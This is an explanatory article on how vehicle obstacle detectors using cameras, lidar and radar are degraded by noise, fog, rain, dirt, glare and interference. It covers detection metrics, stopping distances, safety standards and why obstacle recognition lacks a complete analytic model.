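# Neural-network obstacle recognition in driving under sensor noise, dirt and interference

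## How a vehicle detects obstacles and what can disturb it

Obstacle detection is the part of a driving system that determines what lies in or near a vehicle's path, and where, early enough for the vehicle to brake or steer clear. Cars with driver assistance, driverless taxis and mobile robots all do this in broadly the same way. Cameras, lidar and radar record the surroundings, and a neural network turns the recordings into a list of objects with positions. A neural network is a program whose output depends on very many adjustable weights. A training procedure adjusts these weights automatically, using labelled examples, until the outputs match the labels. An obstacle is anything the vehicle must not hit, whether or not the network has a category for it.

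Pedestrians on unlit roads are among the most important cases for obstacle detection, and current cars handle them badly. More than three quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes in the United States happen in poor light, according to an analysis by the road-safety regulator NHTSA cited in 110km.ru's *Сотни жизней под угрозой* (2026). In 2024 NHTSA called automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when a crash is imminent and the driver has not reacted, "now mature enough to require" in all new cars. The resulting standard, summarised in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), requires cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph (100 km/h), detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and brake for them at up to 45 mph (72 km/h). In November 2026 the agency proposed moving the deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA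 Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that it did so because model-year 2025 systems struggled at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests. Land Line's *NHTSA* quotes the agency's administrator as saying that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected".

### Who is driving

How dangerous it is for a system to miss a pedestrian depends on whether a person is also supposed to be watching the road. SAE's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard vocabulary, defines six levels of automation. At Level 0, a person does all the driving. A Level 1 feature assists with either steering or speed, and a Level 2 feature with both, but the person still drives and must supervise. A driver who stops paying attention still has the driver's role. From Level 3 upwards, the system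 performs the whole driving task, including watching the road. At Level 3, a person must take over when prompted. A Level 4 system doesn't need a person to take over within its intended conditions, and a Level 5 system has no limits on conditions. Emergency braking is outside the scale because it intervenes only briefly and doesn't change the driver's role.

An automation level applies to a feature rather than a whole car, and it means little without the feature's operational design domain (ODD), which is the range of roads, weather, light and speeds in which the feature should work. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives the examples of a feature for freeway traffic jams and one for a particular neighbourhood in good weather. If the ODD of a Level 4 taxi includes unlit roads in rain, its detector has to find pedestrians in those conditions with no human to correct its errors.

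### From light and radio waves to the brakes

Suppose the pedestrian is 80 m ahead, in a dark coat, and the only light comes from the headlights.

The camera collects the small part of that light which the coat reflects back. Each pixel records brightness, and a colour filter over the pixels lets the camera's processor reconstruct colour. A single camera therefore measures direction and appearance but not distance, which software has to infer from context. In an image 1,920 pixels wide with a 100° field of view, a person 1.7 m tall standing 80 m away covers only about 17 pixels in height and 5 in width. This is one reason for adding cameras with a narrower view. *TURBO* (2025) notes that Waymo's fifth-generation vehicle, for instance, carries a long-range camera for distant obstacles.

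Lidar measures distance by timing a laser pulse, which takes about half a microsecond to reach the pedestrian and return. Repeating this in many directions produces a cloud of 3D points. With beams 0.2° apart, about a dozen points would land on the pedestrian at 80 m. Some designs emit a continuous beam instead of pulses and measure a shift in its frequency, as *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) explains. Lidar supplies its own light, so it works in darkness, but the pedestrian's coat may be hard to detect because strongly absorbing surfaces can return no echo at all.

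Radar transmits radio waves, typically at 77 to 79 GHz, and measures range, angle and the speed at which an object approaches or recedes. It gets the speed from the Doppler effect, the change in frequency caused by motion along the line of sight. Pedestrians are difficult targets for radar. *Collaborative Perception Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists weak reflections from them and sparse detection points among its main drawbacks. A pedestrian crossing at a right angle to the beam also adds almost no motion along it, so the Doppler shift differs little from that of a guardrail.

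Haeri Boroujeni, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), in *All You Need for Object Detection*, give typical frame rates and rate how well each sensor works at night:

| Sensor | What it measures directly | Frames per second | At night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Direction, brightness and colour of light | 30–60 | Poor |
| Lidar | Distance and direction of reflecting surfaces | 10–20 | Very good |
| Radar | Distance, direction and closing speed | 10–30 | Very good |

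According to figures in *TURBO*, one camera may produce between 479 megabits and 1.8 gigabits per second. The detector has to reduce this data to a few dozen objects, many times a second. A camera image enters the network as an array of numbers, three per pixel. Early layers pass small filters over the array and respond to edges and patches of contrast. Later layers combine those responses into larger patterns that were associated with legs, torsos or wheels in the training data. These intermediate patterns are called learned features because the network develops them during training instead of having engineers specify them. For lidar, the software often sorts the points into grid cells first and then proceeds in much the same way.

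The network gives each candidate object a box, a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The box may be two-dimensional, drawn in the image, or three-dimensional, placed in the road scene. Software then discards candidates that score below a chosen threshold and, in many designs, removes duplicate boxes around the same object. The score is not necessarily the probability that a detection is correct. For example, the share of correct detections among those scored 0.8 may be higher or lower than 80 per cent.

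Detection establishes that an object is present and where it is; recognition also assigns it a class. Czarnecki and Salay (2018), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, define a pedestrian as a person within a road who is neither a vehicle occupant nor a rider. Someone wheeling a bicycle is a pedestrian by this definition, but a network may mistake them for a cyclist. The distinction hardly matters for emergency braking, because the car must not hit either, but it matters for predicting movement, because in two seconds a cyclist will usually travel farther than a pedestrian, and a signpost won't move.

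A tracker next links the boxes from successive frames and estimates where the pedestrian is heading and how fast. It also keeps tracking the object when the detector briefly loses it. Planning software compares the predicted path with the car's own and triggers the brakes if the two meet. Planning and braking both depend on the tracker's estimate, so Czarnecki and Salay want perception requirements to state a detection range, a bound on uncertainty and a time limit, each tied to the driving situation.

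### Missed obstacles and phantom ones

A false negative is a real obstacle that the detector fails to report. A false positive is a report with no real object behind it. Lowering the confidence threshold lets the detector report more faintly visible pedestrians, but also more shadows and reflections. False positives can also be dangerous. Land Line reports 18 complaints that certain Freightliner trucks braked with no obstacle present, sometimes to a complete stop in the travel lane. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2023, and it is still active.

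To count errors, an evaluator needs a rule for when a predicted box matches a real object. The usual one is intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of the predicted and the true box divided by the total area the two cover:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area}(A \cap B)}{\text{area}(A \cup B)}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't overlap. The same position error lowers IoU more for small objects. Seen from above, a sideways error of 25 cm gives an IoU of one third for a pedestrian 50 cm wide, but about 0.76 for a car 1.8 m wide. *Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains that the main score of the driving dataset nuScenes matches objects by the distance between their centres on the ground instead of by IoU.

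Once detections have been matched to real objects, precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports. Suppose a test set contains 100 pedestrians and the detector outputs 90 boxes, of which 80 are correct. Precision is then 89 per cent and recall 80 per cent, with 10 false positives and 20 false negatives. Repeating this calculation at every confidence threshold gives a precision-recall curve. Average precision (AP) is the area under that curve, usually on a scale from 0 to 100, and mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes. Benchmarks for degraded conditions use the same scores on corrupted data.

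AP is convenient for comparing detectors but poorly suited to judging safety. Its basic form gives the same weight to a pedestrian 20 m ahead in the lane and one standing well off to the side at 90 m. It also does not measure time, which is why Song and colleagues assess latency and robustness separately from accuracy.

### The distance budget

How early the car must find the pedestrian follows from school physics. If the car travels at speed $v$, the system needs a time $t$ between confirming the obstacle and braking, and the brakes then slow the car at a constant rate $a$, the stopping distance is

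$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 100 km/h, or 27.8 m/s, a car travels 14 m during a latency of 0.5 s. Braking at 6 m/s² takes another 64 m, so the car needs about 78 m to stop. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², the total rises to about 110 m. The system must confirm the obstacle before the car is within its stopping distance, so the obstacle must appear in the data even earlier. If the tracker waits for five lidar sweeps at ten per second, the car travels another 11 m between the first and the fifth.

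These assumptions are fairly optimistic. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) cites average reaction times of 0.82 to 0.93 s for automated cars from Google and Mercedes-Benz in California, which would increase the stopping distance on a dry road to between 87 and 90 m. Its example for wet asphalt uses a friction coefficient of 0.25, equivalent to a deceleration of about 2.5 m/s². At that deceleration, a car travelling at 100 km/h would need about 170 m to stop.

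Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so a detector that is adequate in town can detect obstacles too late on a country road. Suppose it confirms the dark-coated pedestrian at 50 m. On a dry road, with the original 0.5 s delay and 6 m/s² deceleration, a car travelling at 72 km/h stops in about 43 m. A car travelling at 100 km/h is still doing 66 km/h when it reaches the pedestrian. The carmakers' trade association calls the American standard's requirement to avoid vehicles ahead at up to 62 mph (about 100 km/h) unrealistic, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*.

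Vassilev and colleagues at the US standards institute NIST tested whether detectors recognize a stop sign early enough for a car to stop. Five detectors had to recognize the sign as a simulated car approached at 30 mph. Their average confidence had to reach 0.75 before the car came within its stopping distance of 25.55 m, and stay at or above that level, since a later drop could lead the vehicle to release the brakes. Fog and low sun angles, including night, reduced the detectors' performance most. The evidence comes mainly from simulation, though a limited set of runs in a real car were consistent with it. Bad weather leaves less room to stop because water on the road lengthens the stopping distance and fog shortens the distance at which the detector becomes confident.

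### Four kinds of disturbance

A corruption is any difference between the data a sensor records and what a clean sensor would record in clear conditions. Its causes fall into four groups, which behave differently over time and need different remedies.

Sensor noise is random error that arises in the sensor itself, such as the grain in a photograph taken at night. Because the error varies from one frame to the next, combining several frames removes much of it but adds some delay.

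Pollution is matter in the air or on the sensor that blocks, scatters or bends the signal, such as mud on a lidar window. More frames do not help with the mud, because it is in the same place in all of them. Published accounts of pollution in the air can be inconsistent. Haeri Boroujeni and colleagues rate lidar "poor" in adverse weather in their comparison table, but their text calls it accurate and reliable in heavy rain, snow and fog. The table is more reliable, because Possenti and colleagues list shorter range and sparser point clouds as effects of all three.

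Accidental interference is energy from another source that nobody aimed at the sensor. An oncoming car's headlights dazzle the camera, and another car's lidar can add false points to the point cloud. *Synthesizing and Identifying Noise Levels in Autonomous Vehicle Camera Radar Datasets* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a power transformer disturbs a car's radar just as the vehicle in front brakes. The radar places that vehicle much too far away, and the car hits it.

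Deliberate interference is energy that someone aims at a sensor, for example by shining a laser pointer into a camera. It may be physically identical to accidental interference, but its statistics differ because an attacker can choose the moment and the target that do the most harm. Vassilev and colleagues included graffiti and printed patches on stop signs in their tests. These pose a related problem, in which the sensor works perfectly but someone has tampered with the scene it records.

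Possenti and colleagues instead sort faults by origin into hardware, environmental, calibration, software and "synergistic" classes. Fog, mud, glare and signals from other lidars all fall into the environmental class, and deliberate attacks have no class. The scheme also covers defects that the four groups above leave out, such as dead pixels, a misaligned camera or a firmware error. The synergistic class is for simultaneous faults whose combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. On a wet night, for example, the image can be grainy and the lens covered in drops, and oncoming headlights can turn each drop into a bright smear across the few pixels where a pedestrian would be.

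## What fog, rain, dirt, glare and other transmitters do to sensor signals

The effects of uniform fog are the easiest to calculate. The fog's density and the distance to a pedestrian are enough to work out how much of the light from the pedestrian reaches a camera and how much of a laser pulse comes back. Spray, mud and glare obey the same physics, but calculating their effects requires details that nobody can measure from a moving car.

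### Cameras in fog

Fog droplets scatter part of the pedestrian's light out of the camera's line of sight, so less of it arrives. They also scatter daylight from the surroundings into the line of sight, which lays a pale veil over the image. The haze equation, or Koschmieder's law, adds the two contributions at each pixel:

$$I = J\,t + A\,(1-t), \qquad t = e^{-\alpha d}$$

Here $I$ is the brightness the pixel records, $J$ is the brightness it would record in clear air, and $A$ is the brightness of fog too deep to see through. The transmission $t$ is the share of the light that travels the distance $d$ without hitting a droplet. The extinction coefficient $\alpha$ sets how fast that share falls with each metre.

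Weather services describe fog by its visibility instead. *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026), a dataset of simulated driving scenes, defines this in the standard way, as the distance at which an object's contrast falls to 5 per cent of its clear-air value. Setting $t$ to 0.05 gives a visibility of $\ln(20)/\alpha$, or about $3/\alpha$, so a visibility of 100 m corresponds to an $\alpha$ of about 0.03 per metre.

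At 100 km/h on a dry road, the car in the earlier example needs about 78 m to stop. Over 78 m of this fog, $t$ is $e^{-2.34}$, so about 10 per cent of the direct light reaches the camera. Suppose that, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, the pedestrian's coat measures 20 and the wall behind it 100 in clear air, and the fog itself measures 200. In the fog the coat measures about 183 and the wall about 190, so the difference between them shrinks from 80 to less than 8. Software can restore the contrast by stretching it tenfold, but this also multiplies the pixel noise by ten.

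This calculation applies to daytime. At night, the car's own headlights illuminate the pedestrian, so the light crosses the fog twice and the share that survives is $t^2$, or about 1 per cent. The headlights also light up the fog just in front of the car, so $A$ is no longer constant.

### Too much light and too little

Each camera pixel collects electric charge in proportion to the light that falls on it, up to a fixed capacity. Once it is full, the pixel outputs its maximum value however much more light arrives, and no later processing can recover the lost detail. *SemanticSpray++* (2024) contains examples from a highway-like test on a wet surface, in which one vehicle followed another at 20 to 30 m. Sunlight shining into the camera or reflecting off the wet road overexposed parts of the image and hid the vehicle ahead. A shorter exposure would have kept more detail in the bright area but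 made everything in shadow darker and noisier.

Darkness makes camera images noisier relative to the signal. Photons arrive at random moments, so the count in a pixel that collects $N$ photons on average varies by about $\sqrt{N}$ from one frame to the next. This variation is 1 per cent of the average count at 10,000 photons and 10 per cent at 100. Amplifying the signal brightens the picture but does not improve this ratio.

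*On the Relation between Optical Aperture and Automotive Object Detection* (2025) compared four lens-opening shapes at low and high amplification. The added noise had only a weak effect on detection precision up to a critical level. The differences between the openings were not statistically significant, but the samples were small enough to miss a modest difference. If real cameras behave the same way, testing only below the critical level will make a detector look more robust at night than it is.

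### Drops, mud and ice on the lens

The front camera usually sits behind a part of the windscreen that the wipers clean. The surround-view cameras, which cover the sides and rear, have no such protection. According to *Let's Get Dirty* (2019), most of the dirt on them is mud or water thrown up by tyres, or dust left by the wind.

Mud on a camera lens blocks light, while a water drop lets light through but bends it. The drop is too close to the lens to be in focus, so it blurs the scene across a wide patch of the image. *WoodScape* (2019), a dataset of images from surround-view cameras, accordingly labels dirt as opaque (typically mud and dust) or transparent (typically water and ice), although water on a lens often produces opaque regions in the image too.

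Dirt on the lens moves slowly or not at all, whereas rain and snow in the air change from frame to frame. *Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* (2022) says that a cleaning system can wash dirt off the lens but does not help against fog. It adds that mud can impair a camera more than weather does, because mud can block the view completely.

Spray from other vehicles is both in the air and on the lens. *A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles* (2021) used a machine that produces repeatable spray around a test car. Object detection in the camera image degraded most at night, with the brake lights ahead on and the cleaning system not working. A plausible reason for the brake-light effect is that the wet film on the lens spread the red light.

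The *WoodScape* dataset includes 5,000 images from soiled lenses in which annotators outlined the dirty areas. *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Beránek, Diviš and Gruber, 2025) reports that some outlines are imprecise and that information from the test images leaked into the training data. Such leakage makes a dirt-detection program score better in testing than it would on a new car.

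The haze equation needs a single value of $\alpha$ and a known distance for every pixel. In patchy fog, $\alpha$ changes along each line of sight, and the equation works only with its sum over the whole path, which the car can't measure. A plume of wheel spray is dense in the middle, thin at the edges and different in the next frame. The equation doesn't apply to dirt on the lens, because the loss doesn't depend on the distance to the object. Engineers use set procedures instead. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025) divides an image into a 10 × 10 grid, scatters dirt patches at random within each cell and makes them stronger where the underlying image is bright. The result is repeatable and comes in three severities, but the random positions don't model how a tyre throws mud.

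### Lidar echoes in fog

A lidar pulse has to cross the fog on the way out and again on the way back. For a surface that is larger than the laser spot, the power $P$ that returns from a distance $R$ follows

$$P \propto \frac{\rho\, e^{-2\alpha R}}{R^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the reflectivity of the surface. The narrow beam delivers all its remaining light to the target, but the target scatters the light in many directions, and the share that enters the receiver shrinks with the square of the distance. The factor of 2 in the exponent accounts for the round trip.

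Panwar and colleagues simulate three densities of fog. For an obstacle 78 m away, the two equations give these figures:

| Visibility | $\alpha$ per metre | Direct light surviving one way | Lidar pulse surviving the round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 165 m | 0.018 | 25% | 6% |
| 100 m | 0.030 | 10% | 0.9% |
| 50 m | 0.060 | 0.9% | 0.009% |

These losses add to the loss from distance. A lidar that can just detect a certain surface at 200 m in clear air receives an equally strong echo from it at only about 48 m when visibility is 100 m. A car travelling at 100 km/h cannot stop in that distance, although a person looking in the same direction could still make out large objects twice as far away.

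The table uses the same $\alpha$ for visible light and for the lidar, as Panwar and colleagues do. This is reasonable for typical fog, because the droplets are mostly larger than either wavelength. *An Overview of Autonomous Vehicles Sensors and Their Vulnerability to Weather Conditions* gives droplet sizes of 1 to 20 micrometres, while most automotive lidars emit at 0.905 or 1.55 micrometres. The assumption is weaker for very fine droplets, since both the loss and the light scattered back depend on droplet size.

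The laser's wavelength matters more once water collects on the sensor. Water absorbs light far more strongly at 1,550 nm than at 905 nm, with coefficients of 10.8 and 0.075 per centimetre in the same review. A droplet is too small for this to make much difference, but a 1 mm film of water on the window absorbs about two thirds of a 1,550 nm beam in each direction and less than 1 per cent of a 905 nm beam. *Application of Laser Systems for Detection and Ranging* reports that the 905 nm laser kept its performance much better in humidity, rain and fog, and with wet objects.

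### False returns and lost points

Fog droplets scatter some of the lidar's light straight back to the receiver. The received signal therefore has two parts, a broad echo from the fog close to the sensor and a sharper one from the solid object behind it. *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (2021) models the signal as the sum of the two, and later simulators, such as the one in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026), do the same. If the object's echo is stronger, its point stays in place but becomes fainter. If the fog's echo is stronger, the lidar may report a point in empty air a few metres ahead and nothing at the object's position, so a single pulse can contribute to both a missed obstacle and a false one.

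For *Measuring the Influence of Environmental Conditions on Automotive Lidar Sensors* (2022), Linnhoff, Hofrichter and colleagues left three lidars on an airfield in Darmstadt from October 2021 to March 2022 and recorded the weather. The lidars faced boards 50, 58 and 66 m away that reflected half the light. The first 30 m in front of the sensors was open air, so any point detected there had to be false.

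| | Blickfeld Cube 1 | Ouster OS1-32 | Velodyne VLP16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False returns in fog begin at a visibility of | 2,500 m | 800 m | Almost none at any visibility |
| Distance of 95% of false returns in fog | 3 m to between 6.5 and 10 m | 0.2–0.5 m | – |
| Distance of 95% of false returns in rain | 3–14 m | Mostly 0.2–2.5 m | 0.5–18 m |
| Targets lost in heavy rain | 66 m board at about 70 mm/h | 66 m board at about 70 mm/h | All boards at about 50 mm/h |
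| False returns in direct sun | Yes | No | Yes |

At a rain rate of 59 mm/h, more than one in five Blickfeld beams produced a false point, compared with a maximum median of about one in 700 for the Velodyne. All three lidars work on the same principle at similar wavelengths. Linnhoff and colleagues attribute the differences to each sensor's internal signal processing, which the manufacturers do not disclose. An accurate weather model is therefore not enough to predict a particular lidar's output. Snow also produced false points, but at the rates recorded it did not noticeably affect detection of the boards.

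Dust and exhaust gas act much like fog. *Application of Laser Systems for Detection and Ranging* describes tests in which a lidar could not detect objects behind airborne dust. *Weather Classification Using an Automotive LIDAR Sensor* lists exhaust among the things that scatter or absorb the beam but gives no measurements. Spray behind a vehicle on a wet road appears in the point cloud as a plume, and in the tests with the spray machine the software turned parts of this plume into ghost objects.

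Direct sunlight creates false points even in clear air. In the Darmstadt measurements with a clear sky, 90 per cent of these points lay within 3° of the sun's centre, and the points were spread over the sensor's full range of distances. The Velodyne began to produce them at a brightness of around 20,000 lux. Sunlight reflected off a parked car had the same effect from a different direction.

Sunlight also weakens genuine measurements. In *An Automotive LiDAR Performance Test Method in Dynamic Driving Conditions*, a lamp simulating the strongest sun measured in the Nevada desert reduced the average recorded intensity of a target by 47 per cent but removed only 1.6 per cent of its points. The target was attached to the lamp stand, close to the sensor, so it returned a much stronger signal than the lidar needed to detect it. A dark coat at the edge of the lidar's range returns barely enough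 signal to be detected, so the same sunlight could remove many more of its points.

The same test examined interference from an oncoming car's lidar. The sensor recorded 18,111 false points at a distance of 1 m but only 467 at 3 m, so its protection worked for this pair of lidars. In Darmstadt, by contrast, neighbouring lidars interfered so badly that the team had to discard a fourth sensor, and attempts to shield it failed. Fog could cause interference indirectly, with one lidar lighting up the droplets and another picking up the light. Lidars that emit a continuous beam of changing frequency largely avoid interference from sunlight and other lidars, because they respond only to light that matches their own. According to *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving*, they remain more expensive than pulsed designs.

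### Dirty windows and patchy weather

Mud on the window can blind a lidar. During the Nevada trials, one day on muddy tracks reduced visibility through a front lidar's cover to nearly zero. When the testers reproduced that layer in the laboratory, the number of lidar points on a board 1.5 m square fell by up to 99.9 per cent. A thin film of water over the optics can be almost as bad. In the static spray tests, it caused a lidar model with no rotating housing to lose 96 per cent of its points.

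The effect of partial dirt is harder to predict, because a lidar's laser and receiver may use different parts of the window, so a spot can block one and leave the other clear. Son, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Analysis of Various Blockage Performance for LiDAR Sensor Cleaning Evaluation*, found that the strength of the received signal varied widely with the position of the dirt. An engineer cannot tell which obstacles the lidar will miss just from how much of the window is dirty.

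Like the haze equation, the lidar equation has the weakness of assuming that $\alpha$ is the same everywhere in the air. *Fog-FWL* (2026) used a fog machine to put a local cloud between a lidar and the target vehicles. Different rays lost different amounts of light, and parts of a vehicle disappeared while others stayed visible. The dataset grades difficulty by how much of the clear-air echo remains, averaged over the object. A recording counts as hard when less than 40 per cent remains.

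Patchy fog also makes the effect of fog on lidar difficult to measure. In Darmstadt, detection of all three boards fell sharply at a visibility of around 2,000 m. According to the equation, fog that thin should remove only about 18 per cent of a pulse on the trip to the farthest board and back, too little to explain a sudden loss. The visibility meter pointed away from the lidars and reported one average per minute, so it may have missed denser fog drifting between the lidars and the boards. Moisture on the sensor covers is another possible cause. The 2,000 m figure is therefore weak evidence about how lidar performs in fog.

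Rain varies even faster. In one recording, the rate rose from 4 to more than 10 mm/h and fell back within 20 seconds. The same rate can also come from many small drops or a few large ones. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) finds that published lidar results from artificial rain follow inconsistent trends, and argues that explaining them also requires drop sizes and the distribution of rain along the beam. *REHEARSE-3D* (2025), which draws on recordings made under sprinklers on an outdoor track, supplies some of the missing data, including droplet sizes, wind and visibility. The amount of snowfall is an even poorer guide to sensor noise. On one day in Darmstadt the number of false points per unit of snowfall was around 100, and on another it was less than 5.

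### Radar range and resolution

Radar echoes fade with distance much faster than lidar echoes. The radar equation is

$$P_r = \frac{P_t\, G_t\, G_r\, \lambda^2\, \sigma}{(4\pi)^3 R^4}$$

where $P_r$ and $P_t$ are the received and transmitted power, $G_t$ and $G_r$ describe how strongly the transmitting and receiving antennas concentrate energy in the direction of the target, and $\lambda$ is the wavelength. The radar cross-section $\sigma$ expresses how strongly the object reflects, as an area. The outgoing wave spreads over an area that grows with $R^2$, and the echo spreads in the same way on its return, which gives the fourth power. An object twice as far away returns one sixteenth of the power.

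Engineers state such ratios in decibels (dB), where 10 dB is a factor of 10 and 3 dB is a factor of about 2. If the echo is 12 dB weaker, or about one-sixteenth as strong, the radar can detect an object at only half the range.

Fog weakens radar signals very little. At 77 GHz the wavelength is about 4 mm, at least a hundred times the diameter of a fog droplet, so the waves pass the droplets almost undisturbed. Panwar and colleagues left the radar data in their foggy scenes unchanged for this reason. Radar was also unaffected in the tests with the spray machine. These advantages are why radar is used to back up a failing camera.

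Radar's long wavelength gives it coarse angular resolution. The smallest angle an antenna can resolve is roughly the wavelength divided by the antenna's width. For an antenna 10 cm wide, that is 0.04 radians, or a little over 2°, which spans about 3 m at a distance of 80 m. The echoes from a pedestrian and a parked car beside them may therefore merge into one, unless the two differ enough in distance or speed.

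Water on a radar's cover degrades the signal far more than water in the air. In *Effects of Dust and Moisture Surface Contaminants on Automotive Radar Sensor Frequencies*, Kang, Hamidi and colleagues (2025) spread water, standard test dust and mixtures of the two on a plastic plate and measured how much signal passed through. Three millilitres of water weakened the signal by more than 20 dB where the layer was thickest, while dry dust weakened it by at most 3 dB. They also held a plate with a 2 mm layer of fine-dust mud in front of a working radar. At 77 GHz, the echo from a simulated target fell from 58.3 to 41.8 dB, then recovered to 51.3 dB after the mud had dried in an oven for ten minutes. Because echo power falls with the fourth power of distance, the initial drop of 16.5 dB cuts the radar's range to about 39 per cent of its clean value.

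Kang and colleagues estimate that dry dust shortens the range by 10 per cent, but their formula gives 29 per cent, because the signal passes through the dust twice and a one-way loss of 3 dB becomes 6 dB. The loss is probably smaller in practice, since dust that thick is unlikely to stay on an upright cover.

### Ghosts and other radars

A surface acts as a mirror when its bumps are much smaller than the wavelength. Few surfaces on a street are that smooth for light, but many are for radar, as Kraus, Scheiner and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Radar Ghost Dataset*. A radar wave can travel to a wall, bounce to a pedestrian and return by the same route. The radar locates the source of the echo only from its direction and travel time, so it places a second pedestrian behind the wall. This ghost moves as the real pedestrian does, so a filter that removes stationary clutter won't remove it.

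*Using Machine Learning to Detect Ghost Images in Automotive Radar* (2020) uses 100 recordings in which a pedestrian or cyclist moved away from a test car beside a reflecting surface, went out of sight and came back. The reflectors were parked cars, buildings, kerbs and guardrails, so ghost images can occur on almost any street.

Signals from other cars' radars are a growing problem. Most automotive radars transmit a chirp, a tone that rises steadily in frequency, and compare each echo with the tone they are sending at that moment. The difference in frequency gives the distance. If another car's chirp rises at the same rate and arrives at the right time, the radar mistakes it for an echo and reports a ghost object. If it rises at a different rate, it sweeps across the receiver's frequency band and raises the noise level. *Radar Interference Mitigation for Automated Driving* (2019) explains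 that this noise can hide weak reflectors such as pedestrians and cyclists.

A direct signal from another radar is much stronger than an object's echo from the same distance, because it travels only one way and so weakens with the square of the distance instead of the fourth power. If a similar radar and an object with a radar cross-section of 1 m² are both 50 m away, the direct signal has about 30,000 times the power of the object's echo, according to the radar equation and its one-way equivalent. Signal processing removes most but not all of this excess.

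In *Automotive Radar Performance in Environments with Multiple Interference Sources* (2026), Longman, Mardiks and colleagues at General Motors measured how a radar performs with up to 30 others pointed at it. In one outdoor trial, 15 interfering radars raised the noise level by 6.5 dB, which shortens the range by 31 per cent. With a different radar and 30 interferers, the maximum detection distance fell from 200 to 80 m. Signal quality dropped most when the last ten interferers, whose chirps resembled the tested radar's own, were switched on.

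The type of failure depends on how the radar sets its detection threshold. In a shielded chamber, a radar with a fixed threshold reported many objects that did not exist. Another radar, which raises its threshold as noise increases, reported none but lost some weak echoes.

Longman and colleagues consider today's interference manageable because relatively few cars carry radar, but their simulations suggest that thirty radars aimed at one receiver would be a realistic test for a future highway. Between 23 and 33 surrounding vehicles had a clear line to the test car, whether there were 49 vehicles on the road or 334, because vehicles in dense traffic block one another's signals. When nearly all the vehicles carried radar and nothing limited the interference, the chance of detecting a target fell below 20 per cent in the worst cases. The best remedy was to assign each radar its own slots in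 time and frequency, which requires carmakers to agree on a common scheme.

Bazzi, Miccoli and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Proactive Uncoordinated Techniques to Mitigate Interference in FMCW Automotive Radars*, looked for a way to reduce interference without coordination between the radars. In their traffic simulations, the most effective method was to change each radar's frequency from one chirp to the next, but it worked only when the available frequency band was wide enough.

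The radar equation describes one object, one direct path, a clean cover and a constant level of noise. On a wet road with guardrails and traffic, echoes arrive by several paths, and the signal loss in the cover depends on how dry the mud on it is. The noise depends on how many other radars are in view and how closely their chirps match the radar's own. Engineers can calculate each effect for a fully specified scene, but a radar on the road has to work without those details.

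## Why recognising obstacles has no complete analytic model

For a fully described scene, physics predicts roughly what a sensor will record. A detector has to infer the scene from the recording, and nobody has equations that do this for an ordinary street, for several separate reasons. Different scenes can produce the same data. Nobody has specified what counts as a pedestrian, or can list all the conditions a car will meet. Inspecting a trained network's weights also doesn't show how it will respond to a new image. Only the last problem is specific to neural networks, so a detector made of hand-written rules would still face the others.

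### Different scenes, identical data

In the haze equation, a pixel's brightness depends on three unknowns: the object's own brightness, the fog's brightness and the share of light that gets through. The dark coat in the earlier example, 78 m away in fog with 100 m visibility, gave a reading of about 183 on a scale from 0 to 255. A light-grey surface with a clear-air brightness of 150 gives the same reading from 36 m away in that fog, as does a pale surface with a brightness of 183 at any distance without fog.

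Mathematicians call a problem well-posed if it has exactly one solution and a small change in the data changes that solution only slightly. Estimating the coat's brightness from the pixel is ill-posed because many solutions fit the data. Even if the fog's brightness and density were known, the calculation would involve dividing by the transmission, which is about 0.1 here, so an error of one brightness level in the pixel would become an error of ten in the estimate.

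Lidar data can be just as ambiguous. A missing echo leaves the same gap in the point cloud whatever its cause. The beam may have gone into open sky or hit a surface that absorbed it. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives two kinds of cause for a missing echo from a solid object: matter in the air, such as fog, dust, smoke or rain, and surfaces that are extremely reflective, absorbent or transparent.

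If two scenes produce identical data, no method, including a neural network, can distinguish them from that data alone. A network in effect outputs the interpretation that was more common in its training examples, which is usually sensible but occasionally wrong. Extra measurements rule out some interpretations. For instance, a radar echo from 78 m is evidence against a lone grey surface at 36 m.

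The car also doesn't need to reconstruct the whole scene. If the coat at 78 m and the grey surface at 36 m are both in its lane, both are obstacles, and the car must stop before it reaches either. Ill-posedness rules out a general formula for recovering the scene, but not necessarily a reliable way to detect whether the car's path is clear.

### What is the specification for a pedestrian?

Carmakers develop safety-related software under ISO 26262, a standard for preventing dangerous malfunctions. Developers write down what the software must do to be safe, refine this step by step into detailed requirements, and check each step against the one before. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) discuss an objection from Spanfelner and colleagues that this procedure assumes a complete specification, and it is unclear what the specification for recognising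 a pedestrian would be.

A human reader can use the definition of a pedestrian quoted earlier to decide who counts as one, but it does not specify which arrays of pixel values show a person. A rule that looks for two legs would miss someone in a long coat or behind a pram, and each exception added to the rule would lead to more. Salay and Czarnecki cite evidence that rules only partly capture human categories like this one, and that people need examples for the rest.

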